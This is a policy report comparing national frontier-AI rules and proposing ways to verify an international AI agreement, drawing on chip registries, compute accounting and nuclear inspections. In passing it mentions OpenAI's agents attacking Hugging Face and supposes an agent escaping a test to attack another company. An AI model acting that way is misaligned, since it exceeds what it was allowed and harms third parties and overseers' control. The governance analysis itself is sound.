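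The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm than the American states' rules do, and they cover more models because their compute threshold is lower. A risk assessment under the EU's Code of Practice must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which California's law leaves out. If the two governments exchanged assessments of the same model, California's might have nothing on manipulation, and European officials couldn't tell whether the developer had found no risk or hadn't looked.

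The frameworks also put duties on different companies. California and New York regulate only developers, while Illinois also regulates the auditors that developers hire. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would also have covered the operators of computing clusters.

CSIS doubts that governments agree on basic measures because others copied the EU. President Biden's 2023 executive order was an early influence on both sides of the Atlantic, and many of the same people worked on the later rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired the European working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both California's expert report and the transparency part of the European code. The same few companies lobbied on all of these texts. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of what governments outside this circle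 would accept.

Six of the nine frameworks are American state bills, of which one was vetoed and two have not passed. The other three are the European code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. The comparison leaves out the national rules of China, South Korea, Japan and Britain. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had still not published its own safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026.

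### What China's rules let Beijing see

An agreement to limit frontier development would achieve little without China, whose companies make the best open-weight models. China has no general AI law and no statute aimed at frontier models. Its regulators write rules for one technology or use at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. In 2026, they introduced or began to apply rules on AI agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information also apply to AI, as the Beijing lawyer Duan notes in *China AI Note*.

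#### Filing before launch

China, unlike the United States, requires a government check before a company offers a model to the public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must first carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Regulators collect information on where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, according to Compliance Week. During inspections, they can also require the company to explain the scale and type of its data and the rules its staff used to label it.

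The assessment mostly concerns a model's output. A technical standard from 2024 requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a random 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of individual rights. A regulator could therefore know in detail how a chatbot answers political questions but not whether it can break into a computer network.

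The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The filing rules have no compute threshold, so a company must file a small model that runs a public chatbot but can use a model trained with a hundred times as much computation internally without filing it. No published Chinese rule requires a developer to announce a large training run, so the government formally learns of a new model only after the developer has trained it.

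New Chinese ethics rules might let reviewers see some projects earlier. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, explains in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the rules require a second review by experts for high-risk AI research, and that a service centre that does the first review may not do the second. Two Chinese standards bodies planned to write the detailed procedures, which will affect whether the review of a frontier project examines dangerous abilities.

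Chinese officials may also learn about training informally, through state-backed data centres or the Communist Party's presence inside companies. How much they learn this way is not publicly known, so a foreign government could easily overestimate or underestimate what they know.

Compliance Week argues that China could extend its security assessment from content to dangerous abilities without any new legal theory. Regulators would need to write standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file. They could then require companies to disclose advanced hacking or autonomous abilities and to report changes when they retrain a model. This would be a much smaller step than creating a licensing system in Washington, but it would still miss models that never reach the public.

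#### Reporting incidents

Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. But China's rule concerns "illegal content", which companies must report to the authorities and give users a way to complain about. If an agent escaped from a test and attacked another company, it might produce no illegal content, so the rule might not require a report.

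China's cybersecurity rules could fill part of this gap. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks have had to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. If a Chinese developer's agents had attacked a Chinese platform as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform would probably have had to tell the government that day. It is less clear whether the developer would have had to report its agents' escape.

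In September 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and handling AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that year added a clause on AI but no new duties for developers.

Court decisions could give companies another reason to watch their agents closely. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when the software is more autonomous. A company defending itself would want records of the care it took, though nothing described here requires it to send them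 to the government in advance.

#### Frontier risks on paper

China's policy documents cover far more than its binding rules. TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator. It covers catastrophic risks and the loss of human control. Companies don't have to follow it, but the Carnegie Endowment treats it as a preview of future technical standards and possibly of regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator has kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework while holding back from new binding rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, version 3.0 followed in September 2026, and the regulator also drew attention to loss of control and biological risks that month.

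China's leaders have said similar things. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation. But in late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI and ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). A guest in ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had put AI safety on its agenda without deciding what it thought of the issue.

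This indecision is clearest in China's policy on open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating Xi's support for open source as settled policy, since Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security. Compliance Week sees three choices: publish the weights, release a model in stages through vetted channels, or keep the full version inside government and offer the public a reduced one. It thinks the filing system is best suited to staged release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Concordia AI concluded that the AI export controls China introduced in October would not end open-weight releases.

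China also lacks an obvious counterpart to the American and British testing bodies. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 to represent the country in international work on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment expected the association to face substantial domestic challenges, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* questioned its mandate at home, its links to the government and its ability to test models.

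The United States has a version of this problem too. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both countries who know most about testing models often lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack testing skills. If the two governments promised to exchange test results, each would still have to decide which of its agencies would produce them.

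### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is the Asian law most similar to California's. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet other conditions. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand documents, investigate and order corrections, powers that California's emergency office lacks. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country.

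The act's maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. The results go to the ministry, so the public and other governments don't get the kind of document that California requires. Korea and California use the same numerical threshold, but Korea adds other conditions, so a model could pass the threshold in both places while its developer has duties only in California.

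Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI creates a national strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then advise or guide the companies involved. The act contains no fines and no special duties for frontier models. The government could still get useful information, because large companies in Japan often follow official guidance, but it would have little recourse if a foreign developer refused to answer.

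Britain has no statute for frontier developers, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree international principles before passing one. The government relies on its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which tests models that companies choose to share before release. A separate cybersecurity bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and also cover data centres. Officials might then learn of an attack by an AI agent on a hospital, but the bill would not place a general duty on developers to report how their models behave.

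| Country | Main measure | Main trigger | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures, 2023 | A public service able to influence opinion | Data sources, algorithm details and content tests |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, 2026 | At least 10^26 operations, plus further conditions | Results of the developer's risk management |
| Japan | AI promotion act, 2025 | No trigger specific to frontier models | Answers that companies choose to give |
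| Britain | Voluntary testing since 2023 | The developer's consent | Access to some models before release |

These four governments would each have different information to share about the same model. One government's file would contain political test questions, another's would contain an account of risk management, a third's might contain a few letters, and the fourth's would contain a set of hacking tests. Only South Korea's file would much resemble an American or European one.

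### Where governments already exchange information

The most developed common reporting form comes from the G7's Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, but not Meta or xAI.

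Asking every company the same questions makes the answers easier to find, but not always easy to compare. Companies reply in their own words, and nobody audits the replies. Two developers might both report that they carry out adversarial testing, although one spent three days on it and the other hired outside experts for three months. A few numerical questions, such as how many days outsiders spent testing a model before release, would improve the framework with little extra effort. The framework also covers companies' general practices, so a government couldn't use it to learn about a particular training run.

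The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which Wei and Heim describe as a system that searches the web for news reports and classifies them. It therefore finds only what journalists have reported. It also covers a wide range of events, and one entry, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), classifies a speech by Li Qiang as an AI hazard. A count of entries would be weak evidence of whether models were becoming more dangerous.

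#### Joint tests

Government testers have their own network, founded in San Francisco in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. The members have run joint tests. In the first, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results. Later rounds compared how models behaved in different languages and tested whether agents would leak data or help with fraud.

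These exercises showed that small choices of method can change a score. One institute might give an agent more time or better software tools, translate a question differently, or use another AI model to grade the answers. For example, if an agent solves 40 per cent of hacking tasks in one country and 60 per cent in another, the gap may come from the time limit alone. Governments need to settle such details before they can rely on one another's results. Joint tests on widely available models let them do so without revealing secrets.

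The network can't compel anyone to supply a model. It is better placed to agree on how to test models than to decide what happens after a bad result. In December 2025, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to one that stresses measurement and science, which suits this technical role.

#### A treaty about rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The treaty's parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report to a conference of the parties on how they are doing so.

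The convention mostly does not cover frontier training. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it generally excludes research and development on systems not yet in use unless testing could interfere with rights. Each country can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the companies' conduct in other ways. The conference could become a place to discuss harms to the public, but the convention does not entitle any government to information about another country's models.

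#### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for incidents involving "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for very advanced AI. They also planned regular talks on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow development.

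This channel is the only one of these arrangements that connects the two countries whose companies matter most. But either government might have nothing to send, because the incident rules in both countries can miss an escape from a test. On October 9, President Trump's AI task force said that American developers must report security incidents involving their models, but no federal statute on frontier AI backs that demand.

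### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, in 2027. Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four commitments:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
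- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third commitments resemble rules some governments already have, such as California's reporting duties and the Illinois audits. China's filing system would need a public part to meet the second commitment, and Britain has no law that would meet either.

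The first commitment is harder because no government, even one that signs in good faith, can yet tell whether its developers have kept it. Britain's institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

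The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer may be the most useful part of the plan for governments with few testers of their own, since they could learn something about a model without first building an institute.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented Britain in September as an honest broker. Beijing may prefer another venue, since an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, has proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI. A British-brokered deal and a UN framework could coexist, but companies might then have to answer two sets of questions about the same models.

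### Why governments hold information back

Britain, one of America's closest allies, keeps its early access to American AI models only while both the companies and the White House agree. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An administration official said this was because "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win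 for Britain.

Recent events give companies reasons to comply with such a request. Two weeks after the June export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as evidence that the export controls served as a threat to other developers. Some people blame those controls on Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the cause hotly debated. Even as a rumour, the story could make a developer hesitate to give a foreign tester access.

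Published rules would remove some of this doubt. Conner asks whether the unpublished US testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The reported reversal settles that question for Britain at most, while Japan, South Korea and the European Union still can't look up the answer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as fragmented and decided ad hoc.

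Classification is a harder obstacle to overcome. The United States might share the results of the National Security Agency's classified hacking tests with Britain and other allies that have long-standing intelligence agreements with it, but it is very unlikely to share them with China. A government that received only a pass or fail result would have to trust a test it had never seen.

Developers may also fear that a foreign government will pass their trade secrets, such as training methods, to a rival in its own country. A regulator that leaked them once would probably get much less information from every company afterwards. The EU AI Act offers one solution by letting the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. California's law does not name foreign governments among the possible recipients of incident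 reports, so a European official who wanted one would have to depend on the US federal government having a copy and being willing to share it.

Governments could start with information that is easier to share. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely work well for both learning and punishment, because people report less when a report can lead to a fine. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three separate incident-reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Reports in a similar system for AI could leave out the company's name and training methods and describe only what the model did, which weakness allowed it and how the developer fixed it. If an agent escaped through a flaw in widely used sandbox software, a developer in another country could repair the same flaw before its own agents found it.

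## How could national records be used to verify an international agreement?

A government can learn from a foreign incident report even if the report leaves things out. A partner in an agreement to limit AI would need more, because it would worry about violations that nobody recorded. Verifying whether a country is keeping the agreement therefore requires evidence that its records are complete as well as accurate.

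### What a suspicious partner would need to know

An agreement might cover any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

- Large training runs: how many AI chips the country has, where they are, and whether their work adds up to a forbidden run.
- Unsafe deployment: which models are in use, whether they are the same models that passed the required tests, and whether other copies are running elsewhere.
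- Automated AI research: how much computation developers give to AI agents that do research, and how much of the agents' work people check.
- Minimum safeguards: whether developers have the promised protections, and whether those protections work.

The most useful records that today's laws produce are about safeguards. Foreign governments can already read the safety frameworks that developers publish under Californian law, and an agreement could replace the vaguer promises in them with a common scale. For security, the research organisation RAND has defined five levels, SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met SL3, which is meant to stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. A government that joined the agreement could ask which level each developer had reached and who had confirmed it.

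Deployment is harder to check, partly because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers only the detection of unauthorised development and leaves deployment to future work. One approach is to secure the model weights so that they can't leave a particular data centre, then monitor that data centre closely. This would not work for an open-weight model, since anyone may already have a copy.

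Automated research is hard to detect from outside a company because chips that run research agents look much like chips that answer customers' questions, so the best figures come from the companies. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI thinks such disclosures should eventually be mandatory, but a foreign government could not check the ratio without access to the company's logs.

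### What researchers think is possible

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford, concluded that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They made four pessimistic assumptions, so that their methods would also work in easier conditions:

- Developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
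- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computation can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI on their secrets.
- A treaty might have to regulate even those secret uses in detail.

Under these assumptions, countries could already verify an agreement to pool chips or money for a common project. They could also verify transfers of knowledge or chips, if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, including any limit on training runs, but Harack and colleagues think they could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI weapons would remain poor, because armies will not let rivals examine the devices.

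The proposed system for data centres would let a country prove what its chips had computed without showing its partner the code or the model. It would work in four steps.

1. While a job runs, trusted hardware computes a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, from the code, data and model weights. The string doesn't reveal what they contain, but changing any of them would produce a different string.
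2. The country gives the string to its partner.
3. The country later sends the code, data and weights to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together. The string proves that these are the originals.
4. The neutral data centre runs the partner's tests and releases only the results, such as whether the job broke an agreed limit.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Another option is to add new devices to the data centre's network, which would not require redesigning the chips. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might build and install such devices in as little as several months. Both options require the neutral data centre, and inspectors would have to confirm that no chip operates outside the monitored system.

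*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compared a wider range of methods, assuming that a well-resourced government would be the one breaking the agreement.

| Method | What it could establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number and location of declared chips | Inspectors need access to data centres |
| Location checks built into chips | Rough location, from how quickly a chip answers distant servers | A cheat might extract the chip's secret key and fake its location |
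| Compute accounting | Whether declared jobs leave enough chip time for a forbidden run | Both sides need a trusted place to re-run jobs |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the chips can serve users but can't efficiently join a large training run | Inspectors must monitor the equipment |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | That the chip is doing the declared job | Design and testing could take up to two years |
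| Secure testing inside a chip | That the tested model is the one in use | Current chips may not withstand attack by a state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claim | Witnesses may be unreliable or afraid |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most of the other methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Someone trying to cheat could split a training run across many small sites that are hard to find. But few companies make the chips, and governments could require all of them to record their sales.

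All of these methods can fail, so researchers generally want to combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, using tools such as on-chip features, network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. The studies agree on much, but they are not fully independent, since Scher also contributed to the Oxford study. None has tested a complete system against a government trying to cheat.

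### How nuclear inspectors use a country's own accounts

Nuclear inspectors start with a country's own records. Under the standard safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state without nuclear weapons must run a national system that accounts for all its nuclear material. Operators record every delivery and shipment and measure the material they hold. The national authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors then check them.

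The central calculation is simple:

unaccounted material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 108, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause may be measurement error or theft. Inspectors weigh containers, analyse samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the accounts must be accurate enough to reveal a loss of that size. They may not be at a very large plant. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could be missing and the difference would still be within the measurement error.

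North Korea's case shows how inspectors can detect a false declaration. In 1992, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA inspectors took samples, and the chemistry indicated several operations in different years. American satellite images then showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong, but they never established how much plutonium was missing.

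Iraq's case showed a different weakness, which is that inspectors can learn almost nothing from national accounts alone about material a state never enters in them. Until 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found its accounts in order. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which participating states declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access, including to undeclared locations.

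### How the chemical weapons treaty covers companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI in one important way, because it covers private companies that make dangerous goods for ordinary purposes. Each member must pass laws that bind its companies and must appoint a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Factories that handle listed chemicals above set quantities report to their government every year. The government declares those factories to the inspectorate, which visits some of them.

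In the United States, chemical companies file these reports with the Commerce Department. Congress would therefore have a precedent for companies giving that department information that the country uses to report to an international body. The AI security office proposed in the FRONTIER Act would be in the same department.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at any site, declared or not. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the member that demanded it. Inspectors have had more success questioning members' declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Inspectors then spent years comparing its statements with samples, documents and interviews, and Syria repeatedly had to amend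 its declaration.

### From a company's report to a verified fact

An AI agreement could follow the same sequence.

1. The company reports. The operator of a data centre lists its chips by serial number and records how long each one spent on each job. The developer records how much computation went into each stage of training.
2. The state checks and declares. A national authority compares the reports with chip sellers' records and electricity use, and sends its own inspectors where the figures don't match. It then gives its partners a declaration, a formal statement of the country's chips, data centres and large training runs.
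3. Partners test the declaration. They compare it with their own export records, satellite images and intelligence.
4. Inspection settles doubts. International inspectors count chips, examine seals and cameras, and have a neutral data centre re-run parts of disputed jobs.

Satellites can reveal a new data centre and its power lines, but not what it computes. Harack and colleagues doubt that even spies could reliably follow every job inside a rival's data centres. Outside evidence is therefore most useful for catching a country that leaves an entire site out of its declaration. A country that declares a site but lies about the work done there would probably escape notice until the fourth step.

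The fourth step is harder for AI than for the older cases. Plutonium leaves physical traces for years, while a training run leaves mostly computer logs, which its operator can delete. An operator can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work without moving it. Someone can take a copy of a finished model elsewhere while the original stays in place. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall as quickly.

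The politics of inspecting AI developers also differ from those of nuclear inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from the full inspections that other members accept. A similar exemption for the leading AI states would exempt the United States and China from inspection, and nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. To cover these developers, an agreement would need both countries to accept inspections that they have never allowed for most of their nuclear weapons work.

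AI also has features that make verification easier. Only a few companies train frontier models, and chips can carry serial numbers. If operators must produce cryptographic commitments while a job runs, they can't change its record later without the change being obvious. But they have to make these commitments from the start, because inspectors can't recover them afterwards if they were never made.

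### What today's records could contribute

The table matches the main existing and proposed duties to the agreements they could support.

| Duty | Use in verification | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Shows which safeguards a developer promises | The developer chooses its own standards |
| Transparency report on a new model (California; New York from 2027) | Identifies released models and summarises their tests | Gives no compute figure and omits models kept inside the company |
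| Summaries of risk from internal use (California) | Could warn of dangerous unreleased models | Cover only the assessments the developer chose to do, and California has no clear authority to share them abroad |
| Incident reports (California, EU; New York from 2027) | Show where safeguards failed | Triggers are narrow or unclear, and silence proves little |
| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois from 2028) | Confirms that a developer followed its framework | Doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough |
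| Adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act, proposed) | Tests whether safeguards work | Partners would have to trust an American licence |
| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations (EU) | Declares a large training run | Relies on the developer's own figure, and its reach over unreleased models is disputed |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Could reveal hidden projects | Offers no route to a foreign government or international inspectorate |
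| Quarterly reports on automated research (proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Track how much work AI agents do | Developers have no common way to measure it |
| Chip registry and data-centre usage reports (proposed by Belfield) | Show how much training a country could do | Don't show whether a reported job is genuine |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the September 2026 White House accord is voluntary. The government therefore could not present it to a partner as binding on the companies.

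The American state laws therefore produce extensive records of safety practices but almost none of chips, data centres or training runs. While it was in force, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report some information about all three. It covered any cluster of chips in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second.

European law requires more of the missing records. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It must also document the computation used and the training time, and give these figures to the AI Office on request. A separate energy-efficiency law requires data centres whose computers need at least 500 kilowatts to report their electricity use each year. These reports don't count AI chips because legislators wrote the rule for climate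 policy, but an inspector could use them to check whether a site's declared number of chips was plausible.

Nobody in either place can add up a country's chips and compare the total with its declared training runs. Belfield would begin with a unique identity for each advanced chip and a registry of owners. Sellers and buyers would then record each transfer, and auditors would check whether randomly chosen chips were at their registered locations. Data centres would also send auditors anonymised usage reports. In one version, an auditor sends a small puzzle to random chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that responds too slowly may be running an undeclared job.

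The hardest part of setting up the registry would be recording the chips already in the country. A government can require sellers to record new chips, but it must find existing ones by asking their owners and inspecting sites. If a country has 2 million advanced chips and the government misses 5 per cent of them, 100,000 would go unregistered. Gaming chips would also be difficult to cover. The most powerful ones are nearly as capable as dedicated AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, but registering every one would mean tracking the property of millions of ordinary people.

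A compute registry is the main thing missing for verifying a limit on training runs, because without one a partner can't judge whether a declaration is complete. A registry matters less for the other three kinds of agreement, since even a perfect list of chips would not show whether a developer's safeguards worked, whether a model in use had passed its tests, or whether people were supervising research agents. Those agreements depend more on giving independent evaluators access to the companies.

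### A hidden run in a declared data centre

Consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a training run gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The country declares the site and reports a permitted training run, but the operator secretly diverts a tenth of the chips' time to another model. The hidden run uses about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which is about three times the EU threshold and less than a third of the American one. The country would be cheating if the agreement adopted the EU's figure, but under the American figure the run would be legal and the country would not have to declare it.

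A chip registry would not expose the hidden run, since all 100,000 chips are where they should be. Electricity records would not expose it either, because the chips draw power whichever model they are training, and satellite images would show the same building in either case.

Compute accounting might reveal the diversion. The site has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and the diversion takes 21.6 million of them. An honest operator can show which jobs used those hours or prove that the chips were idle, but a dishonest one has to invent an explanation, which it could do in two obvious ways.

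The operator could add invented jobs to the log, so that a tenth of the recorded work never happened. Inspectors could choose 30 equal pieces of logged work at random and have the neutral data centre re-run them. If re-running always exposes an invented piece, the chance that the inspectors find none is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent.

The operator could also exaggerate how long the permitted run took. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the operator could declare 36 per cent, and the run would appear to fill the whole 90 days. Re-running part of the job on identical chips would show that it finishes sooner than the operator logged. But efficiency also varies for innocent reasons, including broken parts and slow networks, so a gap of four percentage points might not convince anyone that the operator lied.

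The lower the agreement's threshold, the more precise the accounts have to be. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 32 per cent of this site's capacity, which is hard to hide, but a run of 10^25 would take only 3.2 per cent. With the same 30 samples, inspectors would miss the smaller run more than a third of the time, and they would need about 92 samples to cut that chance to 5 per cent.

A developer could make cheating harder to detect by spreading it over a long period or several sites. Over a full year, 10^25 operations are only 0.8 per cent of the site's capacity. If training can be divided among sites as easily as the Oxford study assumes, four such sites that each diverted a tenth of their computing time for 90 days could together train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the American threshold. Inspectors who examined each site separately would see only a modest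 discrepancy at each. The national authority should therefore add up unexplained chip-hours across the whole country and over long periods, as nuclear accountants do with small losses of material.

A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models but requires much better records. Countries could start with a threshold they can check, such as 10^26 operations, while collecting the data they would need to lower it. This would leave some dangerous models uncovered at first, but so would a lower threshold that nobody could check, which would also give an advantage to any country that cheated.

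### Could an agreement limit ability instead?

Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures as a first step.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its loss is:

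loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The loss falls as predictions improve, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reported that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how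 capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safeguards would have to be in place before each step up.

Loss is an attractive measure for verification because it reflects better algorithms as well as computation. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with a third of the computation, it can build a stronger one under a compute limit but not under a loss limit. A neutral data centre could also measure the loss on secret text and report only the result to both countries.

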